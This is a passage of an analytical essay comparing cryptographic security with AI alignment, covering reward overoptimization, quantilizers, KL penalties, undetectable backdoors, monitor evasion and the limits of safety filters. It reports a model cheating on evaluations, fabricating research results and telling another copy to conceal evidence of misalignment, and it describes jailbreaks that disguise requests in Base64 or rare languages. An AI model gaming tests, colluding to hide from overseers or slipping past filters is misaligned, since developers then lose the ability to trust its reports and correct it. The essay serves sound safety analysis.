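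This ceiling rises very slowly with more data. If the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising that number to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Once a search has reached the ceiling, any further rise in the measured score is error. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, which isn't true of real answers. But the square-root pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments.

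### When the model looks for the flaw

In these experiments, the researchers ran the search and the language model only supplied answers. Current agents can search for flaws in a measure on their own while working on a task, which has begun to undermine measurements of their abilities.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

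METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how it scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of its most informative long tasks. But the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest because of a decision about what counts as success, and rerunning the tests wouldn't settle what should count.

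METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. A later METR update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

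Optimization pressure may explain much of the cheating. If training rewarded a model for passing tests by any means, it also rewarded finding ways around them. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the model was sometimes caught "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

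Some incidents are harder to explain as loophole-finding alone. OpenAI told METR that the model had tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment, which requires some idea of who might be looking for that evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because more dangerous tendencies would then probably come to light too. It would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less visibly, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Removing only visible faults leaves developers with both good models and models with hidden faults. Training a model against a monitor can also hide faults, because the monitor becomes another imperfect measure to exploit.

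### Is there an adversary at all?

Some alignment researchers think the comparison with computer security is misleading because alignment has no adversary. Quintin Pope made this objection in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. Burglars study a bank's defences and change their plans when the bank changes its locks, but gradient descent does not search for ways to defeat a training method that produces trustworthy models. A misaligned model could become an adversary, but only after training has gone wrong. On this view, anyone who assumes a hostile model from the start still has to argue that training would produce one.

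A related objection is that a system searching for plans a grader will rate highly has a reason to find plans that fool the grader, however harmless the task. This problem arises from making high grades the system's goal. Developers can use grades in training without making them the system's goal, just as a student who receives marks may come to care about the subject and have no reason to look for ways to fool the examiner. The number of plans the system compares also matters. In the bell-curve example with equal spreads, the best of three options has an average error of about 0.6, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000.

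The usual answer to these objections is that learning itself puts pressure on false assumptions. Every training plan assumes something about what the training will produce. If that assumption is false, a weak learner may never come across an exception, but a stronger one is more likely to. Suppose developers train a model to write software, rewarding code that works and penalising any security holes that reviewers notice. Working code with holes too subtle for the reviewers to notice earns the full reward, so training reinforces it, even though neither the reviewers nor the model intended this.

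A developer therefore can't dismiss a flaw as too obscure merely because no one is looking for it. Training may not find every exception, and a false assumption does no harm if the search never reaches the cases where it fails. But nobody has a general way to predict which cases a search will reach.

The two sides in the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* are closer than they first appear. One commenter relays Scott Garrabrant's view that the problem is "loophole-finding optimization", and that adversarial optimization is likely to follow if developers get this badly wrong. Another replies that nothing is working hard against a detector of bad behaviour at first, so a very low failure rate matters more than the ability to withstand an opponent. That seems right if the failure rate is the one under training, because a detector can be 99.9% accurate on ordinary behaviour and much less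 accurate on the behaviour that training favours.

How strongly training works against a detector or a reward model depends on how developers use it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares alignment methods that use helper models to train or check a main system. FAR.AI considers the risk high when the main system is trained to maximise a helper's scores, because training then rewards fooling the helper. It sees less risk in training a system to imitate human examples.

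If a helper is used only for a final check, the main system gets no direct reward for fooling it. There is still some pressure to fool it if developers use the result to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings. FAR.AI's ratings of this pressure are subjective, but they replace a yes-or-no question about adversaries with one that developers can answer for each part of a training process. FAR.AI also notes that the "adversary" in practice may be just gradient descent.

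### How a search differs from an attacker

Unlike an attacker, who picks the flaw that harms the defender most, optimization selects whatever adds most to the score. Suppose a bug in a training environment would let a model delete a company's files. An attacker who wanted to hurt the company would use it. If deleting files earns no points, training has no particular tendency to produce a model that does so. Many of the loopholes that optimization finds, such as padding answers, are more of a nuisance than a danger.

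The difference disappears when the score being maximized is the defender's loss. FAR.AI describes an experiment in which researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponent won 97% of its games, although its training used less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. Because one player's win in Go is the other's loss, searching for high scores meant searching for whatever hurt KataGo most. The result shows that a system can be far better than people at a task and still have weaknesses that a search using much less computing power can find.

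An intelligent attacker can also read about a defence, anticipate the next repair and save a good exploit for later, whereas gradient descent follows the same rule whatever the developers do. Its updates do depend on scores, so reinforcement learning somewhat resembles the IND-CPA attacker, who picks each message after seeing the answers to earlier ones. If developers fix a loophole and train again, the search may find another, which can look like a countermove. But gradient descent doesn't plan, so it can't save a loophole for after a trial run. A trial is therefore fair evidence about later runs of the same kind, which helps to explain why Gao and colleagues could predict the results of a much larger search from a smaller one.

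Developers can therefore use a weaker defence against a search than cryptographers demand against an attacker. Bellare and Rogaway observed that a defence that survives a determined opponent also survives bad luck. For the same reason, it survives a search that stays within the limits set for that opponent. Without such a defence, a developer needs the measure to be accurate only for the outputs the search will reach. Checking this is still difficult, because ordinary tests rarely produce those outputs and a stronger search reaches more of them.

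Checking a model becomes harder if training produces one that understands how its developers check it. Such a model could save an exploit for later or behave well during a trial, even though gradient descent can do neither. The concealment attempts OpenAI reported suggest that some models already have part of this ability. If a model has all of it, good behaviour in a trial is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave afterwards.

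## Limiting how far a system can optimize

Developers who can't predict which flaws a strong search will find can still limit how far the search goes. They could cap its computing time, as cryptographers do in their models of attackers, or cap how much more likely the search can make any particular action.

Limiting how far a system can optimize requires a base policy for comparison, such as a model trained to imitate people. An action's density ratio is its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base policy. If the base policy deletes a company's files once in a million tasks and the optimized policy does so once in a thousand, the density ratio is 1,000. A cap on this ratio holds no matter how clever the search is or how much computing power it uses, so it could replace the limit on computation in an adversary class.

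### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed a design of this kind while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction *q* (the top 1% if *q* = 0.01). With *q* = 1, it imitates the base policy, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

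Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base policy. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. All other actions get zero. Its probability *P*(*a*) of taking any action therefore satisfies:

*P*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*

Now give each action a cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives:

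Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost and the sum on the right is the base policy's, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the base policy's. Setting the cost to 1 for disastrous actions and 0 for all others turns this into a bound on the probability of a disaster. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of taking a disastrous action, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance.

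### A guarantee for every cost function

The derivation works for every non-negative cost function, so developers don't need to identify the possible harms. Similarly, a cryptographic proof covers every attacker in a class. The bound would hold even if an opponent studied the quantilizer and chose the cost function on which it performs worst.

No policy with a higher density ratio can offer this guarantee. If a policy makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base policy does, the opponent can assign all the cost to that action and exceed the bound. Among policies within this cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected usefulness, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) summarises Taylor's proofs of these results.

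Unlike most cryptographic guarantees, this one doesn't depend on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard. But it only limits the system's risk to a known multiple of the base policy's risk, and the base policy's risk may not be small.

### Choosing the best of *n* samples

Best-of-*n* sampling, which Gao and colleagues used in their experiments, also caps the density ratio. It can only return an answer that appears among the *n* draws. Each draw produces a given answer with probability *p*(*a*), so the chance that any of them does is at most *n* · *p*(*a*), and the density ratio is at most *n*. This is true whatever rule picks the final answer, so even a hostile judge choosing among 16 answers can't make a harmful one more than 16 times as likely.

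Gao and colleagues treated log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* as the exact Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of best-of-*n*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability ½, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is close to the true value when the model rarely produces the same answer twice, as with long texts.

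The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the optimized policy's answers. For best-of-16, this average is at most 1.84, while the logarithm of the largest possible ratio is 2.77.

Sampling also gives a simple way to approximate a quantilizer. A developer can draw 1,000 answers from the base policy and pick at random from the ten with the highest scores. Each draw has at most a one in ten chance of being picked, so no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy. This method needs a lot of samples when *q* is very small. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem, and GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

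### Five rounds of best-of-16

Developers can also train a new model to imitate the selected answers, then sample from that model and select again. Meta used best-of-*n* answers in this way to fine-tune Llama 2, according to Beirami and colleagues.

Suppose a developer does five rounds of best-of-16, each starting from the previous round's model, and each new model imitates the selected answers perfectly. Each round can multiply an answer's probability by up to 16, so five rounds can multiply it by up to 16⁵ = 1,048,576. If the original model gives a harmful answer once in a billion times, this bound guarantees only that the final model does so at most about once in a thousand times.

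The final model comes close to this limit only if the score strongly favours the harmful answer. If the score is unrelated to the harm, the probability doesn't change. But a developer relying on the guarantee doesn't know which case applies.

Choosing the best of 1,048,576 answers in a single round allows the same ratio, but the system must generate all of those answers for every task. If the model is trained between rounds, the final model needs to write only one answer per task. A cap on computing time per task would therefore limit single-round selection but not repeated training.

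Developers have to measure the change from the original model, because KL divergences between successive models don't add up reliably. If all five rounds use the same score, each model diverges from the previous one by at most 1.84, for a total of 9.2, but the final model can diverge from the original by as much as 12.9. Density ratios are easier to track, since developers can multiply the caps for each round.

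### Many decisions in a row

A similar problem arises when a system makes many decisions. Applying a quantilizer to each of *T* decisions separately can make a sequence of decisions up to (1/*q*)ᵀ times as likely as it is under the base policy. If the harms from each decision add up, the total is still at most 1/*q* times the base policy's. But some harms come from a combination of decisions.

In one of Taylor's examples, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base policy chooses by flipping a coin. No policy can make either choice more than twice as likely as the coin flip does. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million trades it runs the result as a program. The AI could write a dangerous program this way through trades that each look harmless.

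Applying one quantilizer to the whole sequence restores the guarantee but leaves little room to optimize. With *q* = 0.01, the system could fix the outcomes of at most six of the million trades, because each fixed outcome doubles the ratio and a seventh would raise it to 128, above the limit of 1/*q* = 100.

### How safe the base policy has to be

The guarantee is useless if the base policy is dangerous, and the base policy's safety is hard to check. A developer who tests it *N* times without a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. Models that imitate people may also match them on common actions but differ on rare ones.

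The base policy also has to be safe in each situation where developers apply the bound. Suppose it is a misaligned model that behaves well until it sees a particular signal, then always causes harm. Its average failure rate over ordinary tasks could be tiny, but once the signal appears, the bound allows any failure rate.

Even the behavior of trustworthy people can be a poor base policy in this sense. Ordinary actions may have large indirect effects, both good and bad, that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could keep most of the harm and lose the benefits, because its measure of usefulness includes neither.

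Carey shows that the best strategy depends on what the measure leaves out. If an action can be much worse than it appears but not much better, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If the hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base policy gives any guarantee. If the hidden losses are limited, the system may do better by choosing the highest-scoring action. Carey considered it an open question whether important real tasks meet the conditions for quantilizing.

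### The price in performance

A cap on the density ratio limits good outcomes as well as bad ones. If the base policy solves a problem once in a billion attempts, a system with a cap of 1,000 solves it at most once in a million. Developers who want a system to perform far better than its base policy must therefore raise the cap or find a better base policy.

For more ordinary improvements, the cap need not sacrifice much usefulness. If usefulness follows a bell curve, a random action from the top 1% is on average about 2.7 standard deviations better than the mean, and one from the top millionth is about 4.9 better. Raising the cap from 100 to a million therefore less than doubles the gain but allows 10,000 times as much harm.

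Some loss is unavoidable with an imperfect score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compared methods for choosing answers with an ideal target policy. For any such method, they proved that there are cases in which it falls short of the target by at least:

¼ · √(*C* · ε²)

Here *C* bounds the target policy's average density ratio, and ε² is the average squared error of the score on the base policy's answers. The further the target is from the base policy, the more a given error matters.

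They also showed that best-of-*n* can increase the average squared error by a factor of at most *n*, and the typical error by at most √*n*, because squared error is never negative. If answers are scored from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.01, it could reach 0.1 for best-of-100 and 1 for best-of-10,000, at which point the score might be worthless. Huang and colleagues found cases in which the loss does grow at roughly this rate. A developer may be unable to tell where the decline starts, especially since that point can differ from prompt to prompt.

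### Average divergence and heavy tails

Developers who train with human feedback often subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty discourages large changes on average but doesn't cap the density ratio, so a policy can make a very rare answer vastly more likely while barely raising the KL divergence, as long as the answer stays uncommon.

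*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a penalty on KL divergence from the original model can fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but are no more useful than the original model.

Suppose an answer from the base policy scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and that these high scores are pure error. The table shows two policies that produce these high-scoring answers more often, each raising the average score by about 10 or more.

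| Score exceeded | Probability under base policy | Probability under new policy | KL divergence | Average density ratio | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10 trillion |

Both policies have a smaller KL divergence than best-of-2, which has a divergence of 0.19 by the formula and makes no answer more than twice as likely. As a policy targets more extreme errors, its divergence shrinks further while its largest density ratio keeps growing.

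The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that the larger model would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and later reward models could have heavier tails.

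If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, the penalty works, and the developer can make the expected quality as high as they like by relaxing it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors are related to quality, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even without heavy tails.

A quantilizer can also fail to improve quality. Kwa and colleagues studied systems that pick at random from the answers that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the score's errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavy tails, raising the threshold far enough brings the average quality back to the base policy's. The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds, but the extra risk it allows then brings no improvement in average quality.

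### Stricter penalties and current practice

Newer methods penalise large density ratios more heavily. Huang and colleagues' method penalises the average density ratio instead of the average of its logarithm, which would rule out both policies in the table. Drawing more answers doesn't weaken its guarantee, because a separate setting controls how far it can move from the base policy. In a test on school mathematics problems, best-of-*n* became less accurate as *n* grew large, while the new method did not. The best setting depends on quantities that developers may not know, such as the size of the score's errors.

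Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied a whole family of limits, the Rényi divergences. Each has an order α. The KL divergence is the case where α approaches 1, and as α approaches infinity the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. With a limit on the divergence for any α above 1, the best policy gives no probability to answers with a score *r* below some threshold *t*, and multiplies the probability of the others by a factor proportional to:

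(*r* − *t*)^(1/(α − 1))

As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, so all answers above the threshold get the same factor and the policy becomes a quantilizer. But with a KL limit, the factor grows exponentially with the score.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a Rényi limit keeps the rise in the average score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. Best-of-*n* has a similar guarantee. In their experiments, higher-order penalties kept the measured score closer to true quality than the KL penalty did. Some of these experiments used artificially created heavy tails, so the results don't show how often ordinary training has this problem.

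Other researchers have instead tried to correct the score by making it pessimistic about unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes a proof that pessimistic selection can beat best-of-*n* in a simplified model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary. Without a limit on divergence, though, protection depends on the score being pessimistic wherever the search goes, which developers can't easily check.

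Some developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have also dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, removes it because such models can move far from the original during training anyway. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks whether the final answer is correct, which removes many errors from the score. But without the penalty, evidence that the original model rarely causes harm no longer puts any bound on how often the trained model will.

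## Polynomial-time bounds and the missing security parameter

A cap on the density ratio works the same way regardless of a system's computing power. Cryptographers usually place the limit on the attacker's computing power instead, which works very well for ciphers. That limit protects much less against a misaligned AI system, because much of the harm such a system could do takes very little computation.

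### Why the limit protects a cipher

Anyone with a 128-bit key can decrypt a message almost instantly. An attacker with neither the key nor a shortcut has to search up to 2¹²⁸ keys, and a machine that tests a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Each extra key bit doubles the search, so ten more bits offset a thousandfold increase in computer speed. Cryptographers can therefore allow the attacker any polynomial amount of computing time, as long as they believe the attack needs more than that.

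This kind of claim is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the key grows, so it can mislead about any particular key. If the best attack on a scheme takes 2^(*n*/100) steps, the scheme counts as secure, because that number eventually outgrows every polynomial. Yet with a 1,000-bit key the attack takes only 1,024 steps. If an attack takes *n*⁵⁰ steps, the scheme counts as broken, because that number is polynomial, but with a 128-bit key the attack would take far longer than trying every key.

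People who build systems need to know how much an attacker can do before a particular scheme fails, as Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, argued in favour of concrete security. One of his examples is CBC-MAC, a method of attaching a tag to a message so that the recipient can check who sent it and that nobody altered it. An attacker who has seen *q* tagged messages can forge a tag for a new one with probability at most:

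ε + (3*q*²*n*² + 1)/2ˡ

Here the cipher works on blocks of *l* bits, each message has up to *n* blocks, and ε measures how well the attacker can tell the cipher from a random function. For 16-block messages and 64-bit blocks, the second term is about 1 in 24,000 after a million messages and 3 in 4 after 134 million. With 128-bit blocks, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ after the same number of messages. Bellare compares the bound with a known attack that succeeds after about 2^(*l*/2) messages, or four billion for 64-bit blocks. A user can use these figures to estimate when to change the key. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) similarly matched bounds with attacks for two popular ways of encrypting.

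Koblitz and Menezes (2019) warn in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* that even a correct proof can give a guarantee that is meaningless at practical sizes. Suppose a problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps to solve, and a reduction converts an attacker that takes *t* steps into a solver that takes 2⁶⁰ × *t* steps. The proof then rules out only attackers that take fewer than 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, which a laptop can run in a moment.

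### A trained model is already inside the limit

An asymptotic claim is of little use to a developer who wants to know about one particular model. "Polynomial time" describes how running time grows with the size of the problem, and a trained model trivially meets that limit because its parameters are fixed and it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. An agent can do more by writing more tokens, running programs or starting copies of itself, but no machine anyone can build could search 2¹²⁸ keys.

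A limit on the adversary's computation is useful in cryptography because breaking the scheme would take more computation than the limit allows. Deception takes far less than the limit. A model with a trillion parameters does roughly two trillion arithmetic operations per token, so writing a 700-token message takes about 2⁵⁰ operations, whether the message is honest or a persuasive lie. Copying a file takes far fewer. A developer who capped computation tightly enough to prevent the lie would also prevent the honest answer.

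Outsiders who attack AI systems often need little computation as well. Villa and colleagues let the attacker in their security game use any efficient strategy, but one attack they describe is to rewrite a harmful request in a less common language or in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. The model can interpret the request, but its safety training didn't cover requests in that form.

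Some harmful projects, such as a long search for unknown flaws in well-tested software, need a lot of computation, and a cap on computation could slow them down. But nobody has proved how much computation such a search needs, and the same cap would apply to a company using a model to find flaws in its own software.

### Tests and reviewers as substitutes for key length

AI developers might still find a parameter that works like key length. Increasing it would have to reduce the risk much faster than it increases the resources required, whatever the attacker tries.

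The obvious candidate for the security parameter is the number of tests. As with a base policy, passing *n* independent random tests gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a system that fails on a fraction *p* of inputs passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. The table applies this bound to a system that people use 100 million times a day.

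| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every ten days |

Ten extra bits make a 128-bit key 8% longer and cut the chance of guessing it by a factor of about 1,000. Cutting the bound on an AI system's failure rate by the same factor takes about 1,000 times as many tests. Low failure rates matter because even very rare failures add up over millions of uses, as Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. A single failure could also affect many other systems if the AI can copy itself.

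Testing is much better at catching common failures. A system that fails once in 100 inputs has about a one in 12 trillion chance of passing 3,000 tests, and each further test reduces that chance by 1%. The number of tests therefore behaves like a security parameter when the failure has a known minimum rate. But a misaligned model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances can have a failure rate far too low for the developer to detect with a practical number of tests.

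The bound also applies only to inputs that come from the same source as the tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The bank checks the program on a random sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that approves any application after a few tiny changes, and it tells customers which changes to make if they pay. If only one in a billion of the applications the bank samples from has these changes, the bank will almost certainly never test one. Customers who have bought the secret will submit only applications with these changes, so the bank's estimate of the failure rate doesn't apply to them, even though it was correct for ordinary applications.

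Adding reviewers looks more promising than adding tests, but it helps less if some faults escape every reviewer. Suppose each reviewer misses a fault one time in five, independently of the others. Five reviewers would all miss it about once in 3,000 times, and ten about once in 10 million. The work grows in proportion to the number of reviewers while the risk shrinks exponentially, just as the chance of guessing a key shrinks exponentially with its length. But if no reviewer can recognise 1% of faults, at least that 1% will always get through. A model that learned what reviewers overlook could make that share much larger.

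### Hard problems help whoever is hiding something

Encryption protects someone who is hiding a message from an attacker. When developers oversee an AI system, they are the ones searching, and the system may be hiding something. Hard mathematical problems can then work against the developers, who are the defenders here, and a longer key makes their search harder.

Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Someone who queries the altered program without the trainer's secret key can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. For certain simple learning methods, they also showed that an inspector can't detect the backdoor even with the complete program and its training data. Any efficient method of detecting it would also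 solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

A skilled person designs these backdoors and keeps the secret. The proofs don't show that ordinary training would produce one, and the strongest ones cover systems much simpler than today's language models. But they rule out a general method for inspecting any trained system and certifying that it contains no backdoor.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) applies a similar argument to misaligned models that misbehave only on certain trigger inputs. If a secret key determines the triggers in a suitable way, no efficient program without the key can predict them better than by guessing. The paper extends this to probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, arguing that the model computes this activity efficiently from its input. This extension seems too strong, because the model has the key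 and must work out whether an input is a trigger before acting on it, so its internal activity may reveal something that the input alone doesn't.

A system may also hide things without relying on a computationally hard problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) considers a monitor that sorts outputs into categories and reads them one at a time. This monitor can't detect a hidden message, however much computing power it has, if each category still comes up as often as it normally would. The developer can respond by sorting outputs more finely, or by adding a source of information that the system doesn't control.

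The limits on computation can also restrict the system. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves that a model that writes one token at a time and has only a small private memory can't carry out many standard cryptographic tasks. For example, it can't produce fresh encrypted messages, even with the public key. Two such models with no secret agreed in advance therefore can't use public-key methods to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The result doesn't cover a model with a large private memory or an agent that can run an encryption program.

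Großmann cites a proof that deciding whether a network meets a non-trivial alignment requirement on every input is NP-hard, even for simple feed-forward networks. No known efficient method can do this for every such network. Großmann acknowledges that this is a worst-case result, so the particular network a developer has trained may still be easy to check. A cipher needs a stronger guarantee, because it has to be hard to break for almost every key.

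### Filters weaker than the model

Developers could also increase the size of the monitor, the filter that many companies put in front of a model to block harmful prompts or behind it to block harmful outputs. A larger filter may catch more, but it makes every request more expensive, and nobody has a formula for how much safety the extra size adds.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, who include Goldwasser, proved that filters much weaker than the model can't give a general guarantee. Their main theorem on prompts rests on these assumptions:

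- The developer doesn't trust the model, and some prompts make it produce harmful outputs.
- The filter's designer can send the model queries but can't use its internals.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Innocent prompts are varied, and the filter has to let almost all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but that take others a long, predictable time to solve, even with many computers.

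Under these assumptions, every language model has an altered version that behaves the same on almost all innocent prompts but responds to harmful prompts that the filter can't reliably tell from innocent ones.

The formal theorem covers only filters that take far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where *t* is roughly the number of steps the model takes and ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would apply only to filters that take far fewer than a million. It doesn't cover a filter that takes half as many steps as the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* describes the theorem more broadly, as covering any safety system that uses less computing power than the model. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it doesn't give the size at which a particular filter becomes adequate.

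Ball and colleagues prove stronger results for a model that cooperates with a malicious user. If the two share a secret, no polynomial-time filter can recognise the harmful prompts, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. The same is true if the model has a public key that the user can look up.

Their result on outputs comes closest to the case of a misaligned model. For every model, there is another of similar speed whose outputs are harmful but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof uses a definition of harm that the filter can't evaluate in the time it has. The paper acknowledges that filtering is easy if harm is easy to recognise. The result therefore matters most for outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a long business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain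 groups of customers.

The altered models are contrived, as Ball and colleagues admit, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like them. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Quanta Magazine reports that Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley and his collaborators have already used a simpler attack, without any real cryptography, to get forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots. They disguised the requests in a form that the model could decode but the filter couldn't.

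Developers could respond by making the filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that developers would then have to align the filter, and if they could do that, they might as well use it in place of the model. This objection is weaker if judging an answer takes different skills from producing one, or if the developer has better evidence about the filter's goals than about the model's. But it shows why developers can't make a filter more capable as freely as they can lengthen a key, which has no goals to align.

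The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model behind the filter when the developer knows nothing about the model's internals. A filter that blocks most known attacks with little computation may still be well worth having.

### Where the limit still binds a model

A limit on computation does restrain a model if misbehaving requires solving a hard problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that a language model that can't break an encryption scheme will give some wrong answers when asked what encrypted messages contain. Without the key, the correct message looks no more likely than a wrong one.

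A capable model could bring much more computing power to an attack, but a longer key can offset that. If a model took over enough hardware to perform 10²⁷ operations and tested one key with each, it would try about three in every trillion possible 128-bit keys. Its chance of finding a 256-bit key would be about 10⁻⁵⁰. These figures assume that no shortcut exists, and AI systems might help find one. Some security proofs hold even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

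Developers can use this protection for particular actions. For example, they can set up a server to install only software with a digital signature that nobody can feasibly produce without the developers' secret key. To install its own code, a model then has to forge a signature, get the key or bypass the check. Encryption can similarly keep a model from reading a file if the model can't reach the key.

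Commitments, the electronic envelopes that Alice used for her coin toss, can protect an audit. Suppose auditors pick 1% of an agent's future actions at random and publish a commitment to their choice before the agent starts work. The agent can't work out from the commitment which actions they will inspect, and the auditors can't change the selection afterwards to hide something embarrassing. If the agent breaks the rules in 300 of its actions, the chance that none of them is in the sample is only about 5%. The auditors must still recognise a violation when they see one, and the commitment doesn't help them do that.

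Cryptography can restrict reading, signing and altering data by requiring a key for each, but it has no similar way to restrict false statements. A model that can't forge an engineer's signature can still describe an update misleadingly and ask the engineer to sign it. If the engineer agrees, the signature is valid and the server installs the update.

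## Capability that grows across training and model generations

A cryptographic proof covers every attacker in its class, including attackers developed after the proof was written. An evaluation of an AI model shows only that one set of parameters, with particular tools and prompts, behaved acceptably in the situations the testers tried.

Another round of training changes a model's parameters, so earlier test results are only indirect evidence about the new model. That evidence may be enough after a small update. But developers train a successor because they want it to do things its predecessor couldn't, and earlier tests are least informative about those new abilities. A model can also become more capable without further training if someone gives it better agent software, a new tool or more computing time per task.

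### The adversary's strength is the product

AI developers can't hope for an incompetent adversary, as a cipher designer can, because the adversary is their own model and customers pay for its competence.

Developers can withhold a model, or try to leave out knowledge that few customers need, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. They also know when their next model will arrive and can study it before anyone else uses it, whereas cryptographers get no notice of an attacker's progress. But general abilities, such as programming and predicting what people will believe, are hard to leave out without ruining the product, so a defence that works only while the model lacks them will not work for long.

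### What a longer key buys

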